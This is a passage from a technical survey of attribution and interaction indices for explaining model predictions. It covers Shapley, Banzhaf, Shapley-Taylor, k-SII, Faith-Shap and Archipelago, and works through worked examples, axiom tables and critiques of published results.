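Patel and colleagues accept the loss of efficiency and compare their scores to gradients, which measure a rate of change rather than divide up a total. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know how strongly features influence the output, but not for someone who needs to account for a particular rating of 0.4. The tokenization argument is also limited, because the axiom assumes that the underlying model stays the same after the merge, while a real language model can return a different output when it receives different tokens.

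### The Shapley value as a least-squares fit

The last proposal starts from another property of the Shapley value: like LIME's scores, it can come from a linear fit. We approximate v by a constant plus one number for each feature that is present, and choose the numbers that minimize the weighted squared error

Σ over S ⊆ N of μ(S) · [ v(S) − φ₀ − Σ over i ∈ S of φᵢ ]².

Tsai and colleagues recall a known result: the minimizing numbers are the Shapley values if the fit has to be exact for the empty set and the complete input, and every other set of size s has the weight

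μ(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ],

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size.

We can check this with "not bad". Both one-word inputs have the same weight, so we minimize (−0.2 − φ_not)² + (−0.8 − φ_bad)² subject to φ_not + φ_bad = 0.4. The one-word outputs add up to −1.0, which is 1.4 too low. The squared error is smallest when we split this gap equally, so we add 0.7 to each output and get the Shapley values, 0.5 for "not" and −0.1 for "bad". The interaction is divided equally here because that minimizes the error, and the fit misses each one-word output by 0.7.

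With more features, the weights favor sets that are nearly empty or nearly complete. When n = 10, a set with one feature has 70 times the weight of a set with five. If all sets, including the empty one and the complete input, instead have the same finite weight, the fit gives the Banzhaf values.

Tsai and colleagues extend the approximation by adding a term for every set of up to k features, so that at order two

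v(S) ≈ φ₀ + Σ over i ∈ S of φᵢ + Σ over pairs {i, j} ⊆ S of φᵢⱼ.

Tsai and colleagues call any index that comes from such a fit a Faith-Interaction index. Requiring a fit does not determine the weights, but the axioms restrict them. Every such index is linear. It satisfies symmetry only if the weight μ(S) depends only on the size of S, and efficiency only if the fit is exact for the empty set and the complete input. They prove that adding the dummy axiom leaves exactly one index, which they call Faith-Shap and which uses the same weights as the Shapley value. If generalized 2-efficiency replaces efficiency, the weights become uniform and the result is a Banzhaf version of the same index.

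A close fit lets a reader predict what the model will do when features are missing. In the team example with eleven people, Faith-Shap gives 0.95 to each person and −0.191 to each pair, close to what Tsai and colleagues expected. But a close fit can also give a feature a score that misrepresents its effect. For "over the moon", all one-word and two-word inputs have the same weight and an output of 0. The best order-two fit, with a score of s for each word and p for each pair, therefore minimizes s² + (2s + p)² subject to s + p = 1/3. The solution is s = −1/6 and p = 1/2, which has half the squared error of s = 0 and p = 1/3. Each word now has a negative score, even though adding a word never lowers the model's output. The −1/6 corrects for pair terms that predict too much and does not measure the effect of the word.

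Whether this disqualifies the proposal depends on what the scores are for. Interaction distribution better describes what each word does alone, while the polynomial fit better predicts outputs on partial inputs, at least under its own weights. An analyst who cared mainly about half-masked inputs might prefer other weights, but would then have to give up one of the four axioms.

### Changing the original axioms

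In *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games* (ICLR 2025), Chang, Lee and Choi return to the single-feature case and challenge one of the axioms, efficiency. They first rewrite the Shapley value of i as its effect on the blank input plus a weighted sum of its discrete derivatives with every other feature, over all contexts. Negative interactions therefore lower a feature's score. They argue that in a neural network such interactions often reflect redundancy or a saturated output, where the feature is important but another could take its place.

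One example is the function max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈), with every variable equal to 1. The eighth feature can contribute 7 and the fourth only 4, yet the eighth has a Shapley value of 2.5 and the fourth 3.25, because three other features nearly duplicate the eighth. The proposed rule, Aggregated Positive Interactions, replaces every negative discrete derivative in the formula with zero, which gives the eighth feature 7 and the fourth 4. When no discrete derivative is negative, the rule agrees with the Shapley value.

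For the model 2·max(x₁, x₂), the rule gives each feature 2, while the Shapley value gives 1 and occlusion gives 0. The rule's scores correctly show that either feature could produce the output by itself, but they add up to twice the output. The rule has more trouble with negation. Suppose "not" alone lowers a rating by 0.2, "good" alone raises it by 0.8, and "not good" lowers it by 0.5. The rule discards the pair's discrete derivative of −1.1, leaving −0.2 for "not" and +0.8 for "good", so the explanation totals +0.6 for a negative review. Chang and colleagues warn that discarding negative interactions can misrepresent a feature's influence when a fall in the output is meaningful, as in regression. Their rule scores only single features, so it does not settle how to score pairs.

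*ESENSC* (2026) keeps efficiency and the dummy axiom but arrives at an alternative to the Shapley value, so it must give up linearity or symmetry. One of its axioms, pairwise interaction splitting, applies only to models whose interactions involve at most two features. The paper presents this axiom as relatively weak because it doesn't directly restrict larger interactions. The paper's five axioms determine a unique rule except when there are exactly three features. Therefore, even when scoring single features, how to divide large interactions can be a matter of choice once the four Shapley axioms no longer all apply.

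*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) also concerns single-feature scores and treats translation invariance as a weaker version of linearity. In its usual sense, translation invariance means that adding a fixed contribution from each feature to a model raises that feature's score by exactly that amount. This covers the additive part of a model but not sums of interactions. With only this weaker property, knowing how a method divides each pure interaction would not be enough to work out the scores of a model that contains several.

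## What do the main interaction indices give for the same function?

Most work on explaining predictions uses one of six interaction indices: the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices, Shapley-Taylor, k-SII, Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf. All six satisfy linearity, symmetry and dummy, so they differ only in how they weight a set's discrete derivatives in different contexts. Because of this difference, the same pair of features can get a positive score from one index, zero from another and a negative score from a third.

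### The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

Grabisch and Roubens's recursive axiom leads to the Shapley interaction index. For a set S of s features, its score is

I(S) = Σ over T ⊆ N∖S of [ t! (n − t − s)! / (n − s + 1)! ] · Δ_S v(T).

Dhamdhere and colleagues describe an equivalent procedure with random orders. It fuses the members of S into one artificial feature, shuffles it with the remaining features, and takes the discrete derivative of S given the features that come before it. The score is the average of this derivative over all orders. In the "over the moon" model, fusing "over" with "moon" leaves two items to shuffle. The discrete derivative is 1 only when "the" comes first, which happens in half of the orders, so the pair scores 1/2. For a single feature, the procedure gives the Shapley value.

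The Banzhaf interaction index uses a plain average:

I(S) = (1/2^(n−s)) · Σ over T ⊆ N∖S of Δ_S v(T).

The Banzhaf interaction index is the expected discrete derivative when each feature outside S is independently present with probability 1/2. It gives the same score as the Shapley interaction index for "over" and "moon", but the two weight contexts differently when there are many features. A pair among twelve features has 1,024 possible contexts, of which 252 contain exactly five features and one is empty. Under the Banzhaf index, the five-feature contexts together have 252 times the weight of the empty one. The Shapley interaction index gives each of the eleven context sizes the same total weight, 1/11.

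Patel and colleagues state that the Banzhaf score of the pair {x₁, x₂} in c·x₁·x₂·x₃ is c. Their formula gives c/2, the average of the discrete derivative without x₃, which is 0, and with x₃, which is c. Their argument that the score should grow with c holds for either value.

### Shapley-Taylor and k-SII

Neither of these formulas contains the order k, and neither index is efficient. Shapley-Taylor, the index that follows from the interaction distribution axiom, has one rule for the largest sets and another for all smaller ones:

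- If s < k, the score is Δ_S v(∅), which is the Möbius coefficient a(S).
- If s = k, the score is (k/n) · Σ over T ⊆ N∖S of Δ_S v(T) / C(n − 1, t).

The second rule also comes from random orders, but all features arrive separately, with none fused. The context for a pair is the set of features that arrive before both of its members. "Over" and "moon" therefore score 1/3, the chance that "the" arrives first of the three. If "the" arrives between them, the context is empty. Small contexts are therefore more common than in the Shapley interaction index, and they influence the score more.

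The name refers to the Taylor series that Dhamdhere and colleagues get by expanding Owen's continuous version of v around the empty input. The terms below order k are the scores of sets with fewer than k members, and the remainder gives the scores of sets with k members. For "not bad" at order two, the linear terms are −0.2 and −0.8, and the remainder is 1.4.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, give the full definition of the n-Shapley values, where n stands for the order and not for the number of features. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, in *shapiq*, a software package for computing these scores, use the name k-SII. The definition starts from the Shapley values at order one and moves up one order at a time:

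1. Score every set of k features with the Shapley interaction index.
2. For every smaller set S, take its score at order k − 1 and add B_(k−s) times the sum of the new scores of all sets that contain S.

The multipliers are the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that starts with B₁ = −1/2, B₂ = 1/6 and B₃ = 0. They are exactly the numbers that keep the total equal to the prediction minus the baseline output. At order two the recursion has a single step,

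score of i = φᵢ − ½ · Σ over j ≠ i of I({i, j}),

and the results are the SHAP interaction values that Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced in 2018 for models built from decision trees.

Muschalik and colleagues describe k-SII as the only efficient extension that matches the Shapley interaction index on the largest sets. At order two, this uniqueness follows from the four axioms, because efficiency and symmetry determine the single-feature scores once the pair scores are known. At order three, knowing the triple scores would still leave open how to divide the rest between pairs and single features, and the recursion determines that division.

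### Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf

The other two indices are the coefficients of the best-fitting polynomial of order k, under the Shapley weights for Faith-Shap and equal weights for Faith-Banzhaf. Tsai and colleagues express both through the Möbius coefficients. For Faith-Shap,

I(S) = a(S) + (−1)^(k−s) · [s/(k + s)] · C(k, s) · Σ over R ⊃ S with r > k of [ C(r − 1, k) / C(r + k − 1, k + s) ] · a(R),

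and for Faith-Banzhaf,

I(S) = a(S) + (−1)^(k−s) · Σ over R ⊃ S with r > k of (1/2)^(r−s) · C(r − s − 1, k − s) · a(R),

where r is the size of R. Each score is the set's own coefficient plus a correction for interactions that are too large to have scores of their own. The factor (−1)^(k−s) makes the corrections alternate in sign. At order two, a positive interaction among three or more features raises the scores of its pairs and lowers the scores of its single members.

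For sets of exactly k features, Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf are also weighted averages of discrete derivatives, and Faith-Banzhaf equals the Banzhaf interaction index. For smaller sets, Fumagalli and colleagues note that there is still no simple formula for Faith-Shap in terms of discrete derivatives.

### How each index divides a switch

Tsai and colleagues collect integral formulas that put the pair scores on a common scale. Suppose each feature outside the pair is present with probability p, independently of the others. The pair then has an expected discrete derivative for each p, and each index is an average of these values over p, with its own weights.

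In a switch with r members, the discrete derivative of two members is 1 when the other r − 2 are present and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is p^(r−2). Averaging this expected value gives the pair scores in the table, and the formulas above give the single-feature scores. These scores hold at order two for r ≥ 2.

| Index | Weight on p for a pair | Score of each pair | Score of each member |
|---|---|---|---|
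| Shapley interaction | equal for all p | 1/(r − 1) | 1/r |
| k-SII | equal for all p | 1/(r − 1) | 1/r − 1/2 |
| Banzhaf interaction | only p = 1/2 | 1/2^(r−2) | 1/2^(r−1) |
| Faith-Banzhaf | only p = 1/2 | 1/2^(r−2) | −(r − 2)/2^(r−1) |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2(1 − p) | 2/[r(r − 1)] | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 6p(1 − p) | 6/[r(r + 1)] | −2(r − 2)/[r(r + 1)] |

By linearity, the table is enough to calculate any model's order-two scores. The scores come from multiplying each row by a(R) for every set R of two or more features, adding up the results, and adding each feature's own coefficient to its single-feature score.

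Shapley-Taylor gives the most weight to contexts where few or no other features are present. Faith-Shap gives the most weight to contexts where about half of the other features are present, and the Banzhaf index concentrates its weight there even more. For a switch that turns on only when all ten of its features are present, a pair scores 0.111 under the Shapley interaction index, 0.055 under Faith-Shap, 0.022 under Shapley-Taylor and 0.004 under the Banzhaf index.

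The single-feature scores differ even more. With ten members, k-SII gives each member −0.4 and Faith-Shap gives −0.15. Both scores are negative even though adding a member never lowers the output. As the number of members in the switch grows, the k-SII score approaches −1/2 and the Faith-Shap score approaches zero.

Tsai and colleagues tabulate the axioms for five of the indices. The k-SII row and the baseline test column follow from the formulas.

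| Index | Linearity, symmetry, dummy | Efficiency | Recursive axiom | Generalized 2-efficiency | Interaction distribution | Baseline test | Best polynomial fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Banzhaf interaction | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Shapley-Taylor | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| k-SII | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
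| Faith-Shap | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Faith-Banzhaf | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

Although the last column has "no" for k-SII, Muschalik and colleagues report that k-SII at order two optimizes a measure of fit with slightly different weights. It is not a best fit in Tsai and colleagues' sense, since they prove that Faith-Shap is the only best-fit index that satisfies the four axioms.

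### Three features and a cross term

Dhamdhere and colleagues compare their index with the Shapley interaction index on the function

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁·x₂·x₃,

where each variable is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. They expect each feature to score 1 and the three pairs to share c equally. Their second test is a majority vote, which with three features outputs 1 when at least two are present. At order two, the six indices give these scores:

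| Index | Cross term: each feature | Cross term: each pair | Majority: each feature | Majority: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1 + c/3 | c/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1 + c/4 | c/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | c/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| k-SII | 1 − c/6 | c/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 1 − c/6 | c/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1 − c/4 | c/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

For the cross term, only Shapley-Taylor gives the scores that Dhamdhere and colleagues expect. They object that the Shapley interaction index inflates the interaction, because its pair scores add up to 3c/2 when the model contains only c. They restore efficiency with the k-SII correction, which subtracts half of each pair score from the Shapley value of each feature in the pair. They report the corrected single-feature score as 1 − c/3 and point out that it is negative when c is larger than 3.

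Their definition does not give that result. The Shapley value of x₁ is 1 + c/3, and x₁ belongs to two pairs that score c/2 each, so the corrected score is

1 + c/3 − ½ · (c/2 + c/2) = 1 − c/6.

The printed value is also inconsistent with their statement that the corrected scores are efficient, because 3(1 − c/3) + 3(c/2) is 3 + c/2, while the output is 3 + c. The error appears in both the February 2020 preprint and the version that Dhamdhere and colleagues published at ICML later that year.

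The objection still holds, but at a higher threshold. The corrected single-feature scores turn negative when c exceeds 6, even though each feature raises the output by at least 1 in every context. At c = 12, each feature scores −1 and each pair scores 6. Faith-Shap, which appeared two years later, gives the same scores, so the objection applies to it too. Faith-Shap and k-SII always coincide at order two when there are only three features. They differ for x₁·x₂·x₃·x₄, where each pair scores 0.3 under Faith-Shap and 1/3 under k-SII.

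The fitted indices are better at predicting the model's outputs on partial inputs. For c = 3, the model outputs 1 with one feature present and 2 with two. Shapley-Taylor's scores predict 1 and 3, while Faith-Shap's predict 0.5 and 2.5. Faith-Shap's largest error is half as large, but Shapley-Taylor is exact for a single feature. Faith-Banzhaf also has a constant term, which is c/8 in this model. Its predictions are off by c/8 on all eight inputs, including the empty and complete ones.

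### The majority of three

In the majority vote, the sign of the interaction between two features depends on whether the third is present. If it is absent, the two together produce an output of 1 that neither produces alone, so their discrete derivative is 1. If it is present, either of the two is enough and the other is redundant, so their discrete derivative is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Shapley-Taylor gives the case where the third feature is absent a weight of 2/3 and the other case a weight of 1/3, for a score of 1/3. The other five indices weight the two cases equally, so the pair scores zero.

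Dhamdhere and colleagues find the zero "unexpected", because a majority first arises with two features. Their objection is to the Shapley interaction index, but it applies equally to Faith-Shap. The Möbius coefficients are 0 for each feature, 1 for each pair and −2 for the triple, so Faith-Shap's formula gives each pair 1 + ½ · (−2) = 0 and each feature −(1/6) · (−2) = 1/3. An order-two Faith-Shap explanation of the vote is therefore identical to that of (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3, a model without interactions. This counts against Faith-Shap if the explanation is meant to reveal that features interact.

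Shapley-Taylor's explanation is also misleading, but in a different way. A model that outputs 1/3 when two features are present would get the same explanation, whereas the vote outputs 1. The explanation's predictions are therefore off by 2/3 on each of the three two-feature inputs. Faith-Shap's predictions are off by 1/3 on all six inputs with one or two features, so if all inputs are weighted equally, its total squared error is half of Shapley-Taylor's.

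The Shapley interaction index gives every pair a score of zero in a majority vote among more than two features. When a function depends only on how many features are present, most terms in a pair's score cancel because the index weights all context sizes equally. The score reduces to the change from adding the last feature minus the change from adding the first, divided by n − 1. Both changes are zero in a majority vote, so a pair gets the same score as in a constant function, even though the vote's output jumps at the halfway mark.

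Dhamdhere and colleagues also call the triple's Shapley interaction score of −2 non-intuitive. But their own index, at order three, also gives the triple −2 and each pair 1, as do Faith-Shap and k-SII. Muschalik and colleagues explain that all three indices reduce to the Möbius coefficients when the order equals the number of features. Another complaint applies only to indices that lack efficiency, such as the Shapley interaction index. As voters are added, the sum of its scores over all sets grows without limit and alternates in sign, although the output is always 1.

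### A team of eleven

In a second version of Tsai and colleagues' team example, each pair lowers output by 0.1 units instead of 0.2, and a person alone still produces nothing. The complete team produces 11 − 5.5 = 5.5 units, so each person has a Shapley value of 0.5. Tsai and colleagues report the order-two scores for all the indices except k-SII, whose scores follow from its definition. The last column adds up the scores for a team of five, which produces 4 units.

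| Index | Each person | Each pair | Predicted output of five people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 3.9 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.113 | 4.0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| k-SII | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.51 | −0.113 | 1.4 |

The Faith-Banzhaf prediction includes a constant of −0.24. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices were not designed to be summed into a prediction, so their predictions here are only weak evidence against them.

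Shapley-Taylor gives a positive pair score, which suggests that people help one another, even though larger teams lose 0.1 for every pair. The score is positive because Shapley-Taylor puts more weight on small contexts. A pair's discrete derivative is 1.9 with nobody else present, since two people together produce 1.9 units that neither would produce alone. It is −1.1 with one other person present and −0.1 with two or more. Shapley-Taylor gives the empty context 18% of the weight, compared with 10% for the Shapley interaction index, 4.5% for Faith-Shap and 0.2% for the Banzhaf index. The Shapley interaction index gives zero only because of the numbers chosen here, and with a penalty of 0.2 instead of 0.1 it gives −0.1.

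The examples in each paper reflect an intuition that the paper's own index satisfies. Dhamdhere and colleagues want a feature's score to describe what it does alone, and they regard a majority vote as entirely a matter of interaction. Tsai and colleagues want the scores to describe what happens in teams of all sizes. Their production rule is a second-order polynomial for every team size except a team of one, so a fitted polynomial is bound to do well. That one-person case determines Shapley-Taylor's single-feature scores. If a lone worker produced one unit, Shapley-Taylor, k-SII, Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf would all give exactly 1 to each person and −0.1 to each pair.

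Tsai and colleagues' other example has increasing returns. Eleven members of a family can each manage a wind turbine that earns 3 units. Building x turbines costs x + 2·log(x + 1), except that a single member can use a turbine the family already owns. Larger groups pay less for each additional turbine, so Tsai and colleagues expect a positive interaction. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair −0.29 and the Shapley interaction index gives −0.12, because the free first turbine makes the second look expensive. They write that only the two Banzhaf indices, at 0.09, capture the effect, but their table also shows a positive score of 0.07 for Faith-Shap. As in the team example, the first member follows a different rule from the others, which puts any index that relies on small contexts at a disadvantage.

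### Generalized additive models

All the disagreements between Shapley-Taylor, k-SII and Faith-Shap at order two come from interactions among three or more features. Bordt and von Luxburg turn this observation into a theorem about generalized additive models. A model is a generalized additive model of order k if it has the form

f(x) = Σ over sets S of at most k features of f_S(x_S),

where each component f_S depends only on the features in S. At order one, the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature. At order two it may also contain a surface for each pair.

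By the theorem, if f has this form, k-SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap at order k all give the same scores, and each set's score equals its component f_S(x_S). Plotting one feature's scores over many inputs therefore traces that feature's curve. Bordt and von Luxburg checked this at order one by training an additive model on census data about travel to work. They estimated its Shapley values with Kernel SHAP, a standard sampling method, and the estimates for the feature they plotted lay almost exactly on its curve. Shapley values can thus describe strongly non-linear models exactly, as long as each non-linear effect involves only one feature.

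The proof depends on how the value function fills in absent features. The interventional version fills them in independently of the present features, so it cannot create an interaction between features from different components. Every Möbius coefficient for a set larger than k is therefore zero. The three indices differ only in how they distribute those coefficients, so they give the same result. The same holds when absent features are filled in from a single fixed baseline.

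The conditional version can create interactions that the model does not contain, and the theorem requires independent features when this version is used. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent and equally likely to be −1 or 1, that x₃ always equals x₁·x₂ in the data, and that the model outputs x₃. Knowing only x₁ or only x₂ leaves the expected output at zero, but knowing both determines the output. The pair {x₁, x₂} therefore has a Möbius coefficient of x₁·x₂, even though the model uses neither feature.

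Even when the theorem applies, the components may not be the ones someone would write down, because a function with interactions can be split in many ways. Take the model x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), the pair scores 1 and each feature scores 0. If the reference distribution instead makes each feature 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other, the expected output is 1/4 with no features known, 1/2 with one known and 1 with both known. Each feature then scores 1/4, and so does the pair. Both explanations represent the model exactly. Bordt and von Luxburg prove a one-to-one correspondence between value functions and ways of splitting f into components, provided that v(N) is the prediction and v(S) depends only on the features in S.

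The theorem also implies that if the exact order-two Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores differ for the same value function, that function must contain interactions among three or more features. The scores can still match when such interactions are present, because the interactions' contributions can cancel.

Such interactions are common in trained models. Bordt and von Luxburg measured the average size of the sets in the full decomposition, weighted by the absolute value of their coefficients, for four kinds of classifier on four small data sets. An additive model has an average of 1 by construction. Boosted trees, random forests and nearest-neighbor classifiers had higher averages, which varied widely between models and data sets. The nearest-neighbor classifiers had very high averages but tended to be less accurate than the additive models, so more interaction does not imply better predictions.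 For models like these, the choice of index affects the scores at any low order.

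## Should a group be scored by its whole effect or only by its surplus?

The six indices above all build a group's score from surpluses but average or correct them differently. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) argue in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?* that a surplus is the wrong number to show people. A surplus measures how strongly features interact, which helps in finding interactions, but they consider a group's contribution to a prediction to be the whole change in output that the group causes.

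### Two negative words with a positive score

Suppose a sentiment model outputs 0 for a blank review, −0.8 for "bad", −0.8 for "awful" and −1.0 for both words together. The table compares this pair with "not bad" and with a pair whose effects simply add. All numbers are invented.

| Pair | First word alone | Second word alone | Joint effect | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad, awful | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
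| not, bad | −0.2 | −0.8 | +0.4 | +1.4 |
| great, funny | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.8 | 0 |

Tsang and colleagues use the example "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". Neither Shapley-Taylor nor Integrated Hessians, a method that scores pairs from second derivatives, gave a negative score to the top-ranked pairs of insults. Tsang and colleagues worry that a user who sees positive scores for these pairs will conclude that a working model is broken.

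The +0.6 is still correct, because the two words are redundant. Once "bad" is present, "awful" lowers the rating by 0.2 instead of 0.8. A reader who sees −0.8, −0.8 and +0.6 side by side can add them up to −1.0. Readers get confused when an explanation shows the pair's score by itself or colors the two words as praise.

The joint effect avoids that confusion but can't show whether features interact. "Great" and "funny" have a joint effect of +0.8 but do not interact. If two features each raise the output by 1 alone but cancel each other when both are present, their joint effect is zero, although their surplus is −2. Scoring groups by joint effects therefore requires a separate way to find the groups, which is why Tsang and colleagues' framework, Archipelago, has two parts.

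### ArchAttribute and the Set Attribution axiom

The scoring part, ArchAttribute, puts the group's actual values into the baseline input and subtracts the baseline output:

φ(I) = f(x*_I + x′_∖I) − f(x′) = v(I) − v(∅).

Here x* is the input, x′ is the baseline, and ∖I stands for all features outside the group I. Computing a group's whole effect requires only one model run beyond the baseline run, regardless of the group's size. Computing the surplus of a ten-word group requires 1,024 model outputs.

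In terms of the Möbius coefficients,

φ(I) = Σ over non-empty R ⊆ I of a(R),

so the joint effect includes the group's own surplus along with everything that its members and subgroups add. For "bad" and "awful" the sum is −0.8 − 0.8 + 0.6 = −1.0.

Tsang and colleagues justify the score with an axiom they call Set Attribution. It applies when a model is a sum of functions of disjoint groups of features, and each function equals zero for some input. Each group's score must then be the value of its function. In x₁·x₂ + x₃, the first two features should together get x₁·x₂, and the third should get x₃. ArchAttribute satisfies the axiom when every function is zero at the baseline. With any other baseline, it gives each function's change from the baseline instead of its value.

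A surplus fails the Set Attribution axiom when the members of a group also have effects of their own. The appendix to the preprint of *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) illustrates this with the function ReLU(x₁ + x₃ + 1) + ReLU(x₂) + 1, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The example does not strictly meet the axiom's conditions, because its output is never below 1, and a sum of separate functions that can each reach zero must be able to reach zero too. Dropping the final 1 fixes this. With x₁ = x₃ = 1 and a baseline of −0.5 for both, the first term is 0 with neither feature present, 1.5 with one and 3 with both. The axiom requires a score of 3 for the pair, but the surplus is 3 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 0.

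Set Attribution is closer to a definition of the joint effect than to an independent reason for preferring it. Someone who wants to know what a pair adds beyond its members has no reason to accept the axiom. Single-feature scores can also satisfy it if they are summed within each group. Tsang and colleagues note this for Integrated Gradients, and it is also true of Shapley values, which are −0.5 each for "bad" and "awful" and sum to −1.0. So when the groups really are separate, the new information is in the grouping, not the group scores.

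### Why the groups must be disjoint

Joint effects add up to the prediction minus the baseline output only if two conditions hold. The first is that the groups do not overlap. For example, x₁·x₂ + x₂·x₃ + x₂ equals 3 when every variable is 1, and the baseline is zero. The joint effects of {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃} are 2 each, which add up to 4 because both include the individual effect of x₂. Merging the groups into {x₁, x₂, x₃} gives the correct total of 3.

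The other condition is that features in different groups don't interact. If "not" and "bad" form separate groups, their scores of −0.2 and −0.8 add up to −1.0, while the model outputs +0.4. The difference of 1.4 is the pair's Möbius coefficient. For disjoint groups in general, the gap is the sum of the coefficients of all sets with members in more than one group, so completeness depends on finding the right groups first.

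### ArchDetect

The detection part, ArchDetect, looks for pairs and assembles larger groups from them:

1. For every pair of features, calculate the discrete derivative twice, once with all other features at the baseline and once with all of them present.
2. Square the two results and take their average as the strength of the pair.
3. Rank the pairs by strength and keep the strongest.
4. Merge pairs that share a feature until no two groups overlap. Every feature that is left over forms a group of its own.

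Archipelago then scores each group with ArchAttribute.

Starting with pairs is enough because, under the statistical definition of an interaction, every subset of an interacting group also interacts. Squaring prevents opposite signs from canceling. In the majority vote of three, they cancel in the Shapley interaction index, which gives each pair zero, while ArchDetect gives each pair a strength of 1.

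A thorough search would average the squared derivative over every context. With 20 features, each pair has 262,144 contexts. ArchDetect uses only two contexts per pair. Because different pairs can share most of the model's outputs, it needs only 422 model runs to cover all 190 pairs.

Tsang and colleagues justify leaving out the other contexts by assuming that no interaction among more than three features arises from a mixture of input values and baseline values. They reason that a blank token means nothing, so "bad", "terrible", a blank and "horrible" should not have a special joint effect that involves the blank. In their tests on a language model and an image model, adding a third, random context changed the top-ranked pairs little.

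Checking only the two contexts can still miss interactions that appear when some, but not all, of the other features are present. Suppose a majority vote of five features outputs 1 when at least three are present. The discrete derivative of a pair is 1 when one of the other three features is present and −1 when two are, but it is 0 when none or all of them are. ArchDetect would therefore give every pair a strength of zero and detect no interactions. An image classifier that recognizes a dog from any three of five body parts would behave this way.

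### What merging hides

Merging discards information about which features interact with which. The model x₁·x₂ + x₂·x₃ + x₂ contains two pair interactions and no three-way interaction, while 3·x₁·x₂·x₃ contains only a three-way interaction. Archipelago reports one group of three features with a score of 3 in both cases, even though the two models have different Möbius coefficients.

Merging can also make groups too large. If the first word interacts with the second, the second with the third, and so on, the whole sentence becomes one group, and its score is the prediction minus the baseline output. Tsang and colleagues therefore kept only the three strongest pairs in each sentence and the five strongest in each image. *H-Sets* (2026) compares Archipelago with another method for image classifiers and sets the number of groups to five. With such a limit, the groups may leave out real interactions,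 and the scores may not add up to the prediction.

The limit can change the sign of a word's displayed score. Tsang and colleagues built a slider that controls how many pairs the explanation includes, and tried it on a review that calls a film predictable but adds that it "jumps through the expected hoops with style". With no pairs included, "predictable" and "but" are negative. As the slider adds pairs, both words join the group that contains "jumps" and "style" and turn positive. Tsang and colleagues present this as a way for users to judge the model. However, someone who sees only a static picture of one setting can't know that another setting would reverse the color.

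### Words outside the group

ArchAttribute scores a group as if the rest of the sentence were blank. Tsang and colleagues discuss "not very bad", in which "not" interacts with the pair "very bad". Suppose the model outputs −1.0 for "very bad", −0.2 for "not" and +0.1 for the whole phrase. ArchAttribute gives "very bad" a score of −1.0. But removing those two words from the phrase would lower the output from +0.1 to −0.2, so in this context they raise it by 0.3.

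*L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) calls it naive to measure a feature's importance by its effect in isolation, and uses the word "not" to explain why other features must be considered too. Tsang and colleagues isolate the group on purpose, so that its score does not depend on the sentence around it. Their method partly addresses the objection, because if ArchDetect links "not" to either of the other words, all three form one group with a score of +0.1. The objection therefore applies mainly when the detector, or the limit on the number of pairs, leaves "not" out of the group.

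One alternative is to occlude the whole group. The preprint proves that the resulting score is also complete when the groups are truly separate. Like single-feature occlusion, it undervalues redundant features. For example, removing "bad" and "awful" from a sentence that still contains "terrible" and "horrible" may hardly change the rating.

Averaging over contexts is a compromise between the two. Harris, Pymar and Rowat (2021), in *Joint Shapley values*, define a group's score as

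φ_T = Σ over S ⊆ N∖T of q_s · [v(S ∪ T) − v(S)],

where the weight q_s depends on the number of features already present, on n and on the order k. The bracket is the joint effect of T in the context S, so the formula extends the Shapley value from single features to groups that arrive together. Harris and colleagues extend the Shapley axioms in the same spirit. A group that never changes the output of any set it joins must score zero, even if its members have effects that cancel, and the scores of all groups of up to k features must add up to the prediction minus the baseline output. They prove that their axioms determine a unique rule for each k. They regard it as complementary to interaction indices, which would give such a canceling group a negative score when its members each contribute positively.

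Because the groups overlap, scores that add up to the total can differ from the groups' joint effects. For "bad" and "awful" at order two, all the weights are 1/3, and each word and the pair get −0.33. If two features each added exactly 1 to the output, each feature and the pair would get 2/3, although the joint effect of the pair is 2. A pair can also get a nonzero score when one of its members contributes nothing. In a simulated model that used only x₁, the average size of the score was 0.122 for x₁ and 0.049 for the pair of x₁ and the irrelevant x₃. These scores have the sign of an average joint effect, but their size is hard to interpret.

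### Scoring phrases

Researchers who study language models had been scoring whole phrases before Archipelago. Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced in 2018, splits the computation inside the network instead of altering the input. At each layer, it divides the internal state into a part β that comes from the phrase alone and a part γ that involves the other words. Linear layers keep the two parts separate. Where the network multiplies two states together, β keeps only the products that contain no γ. For a non-linear function σ, and leaving out bias terms, the new phrase part is

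β′ = ½ · [σ(β + γ) − σ(γ)] + ½ · [σ(β) − σ(0)],

which is the Shapley value of β in a game where β and γ are the only players. The value of β at the last layer gives the phrase's score.

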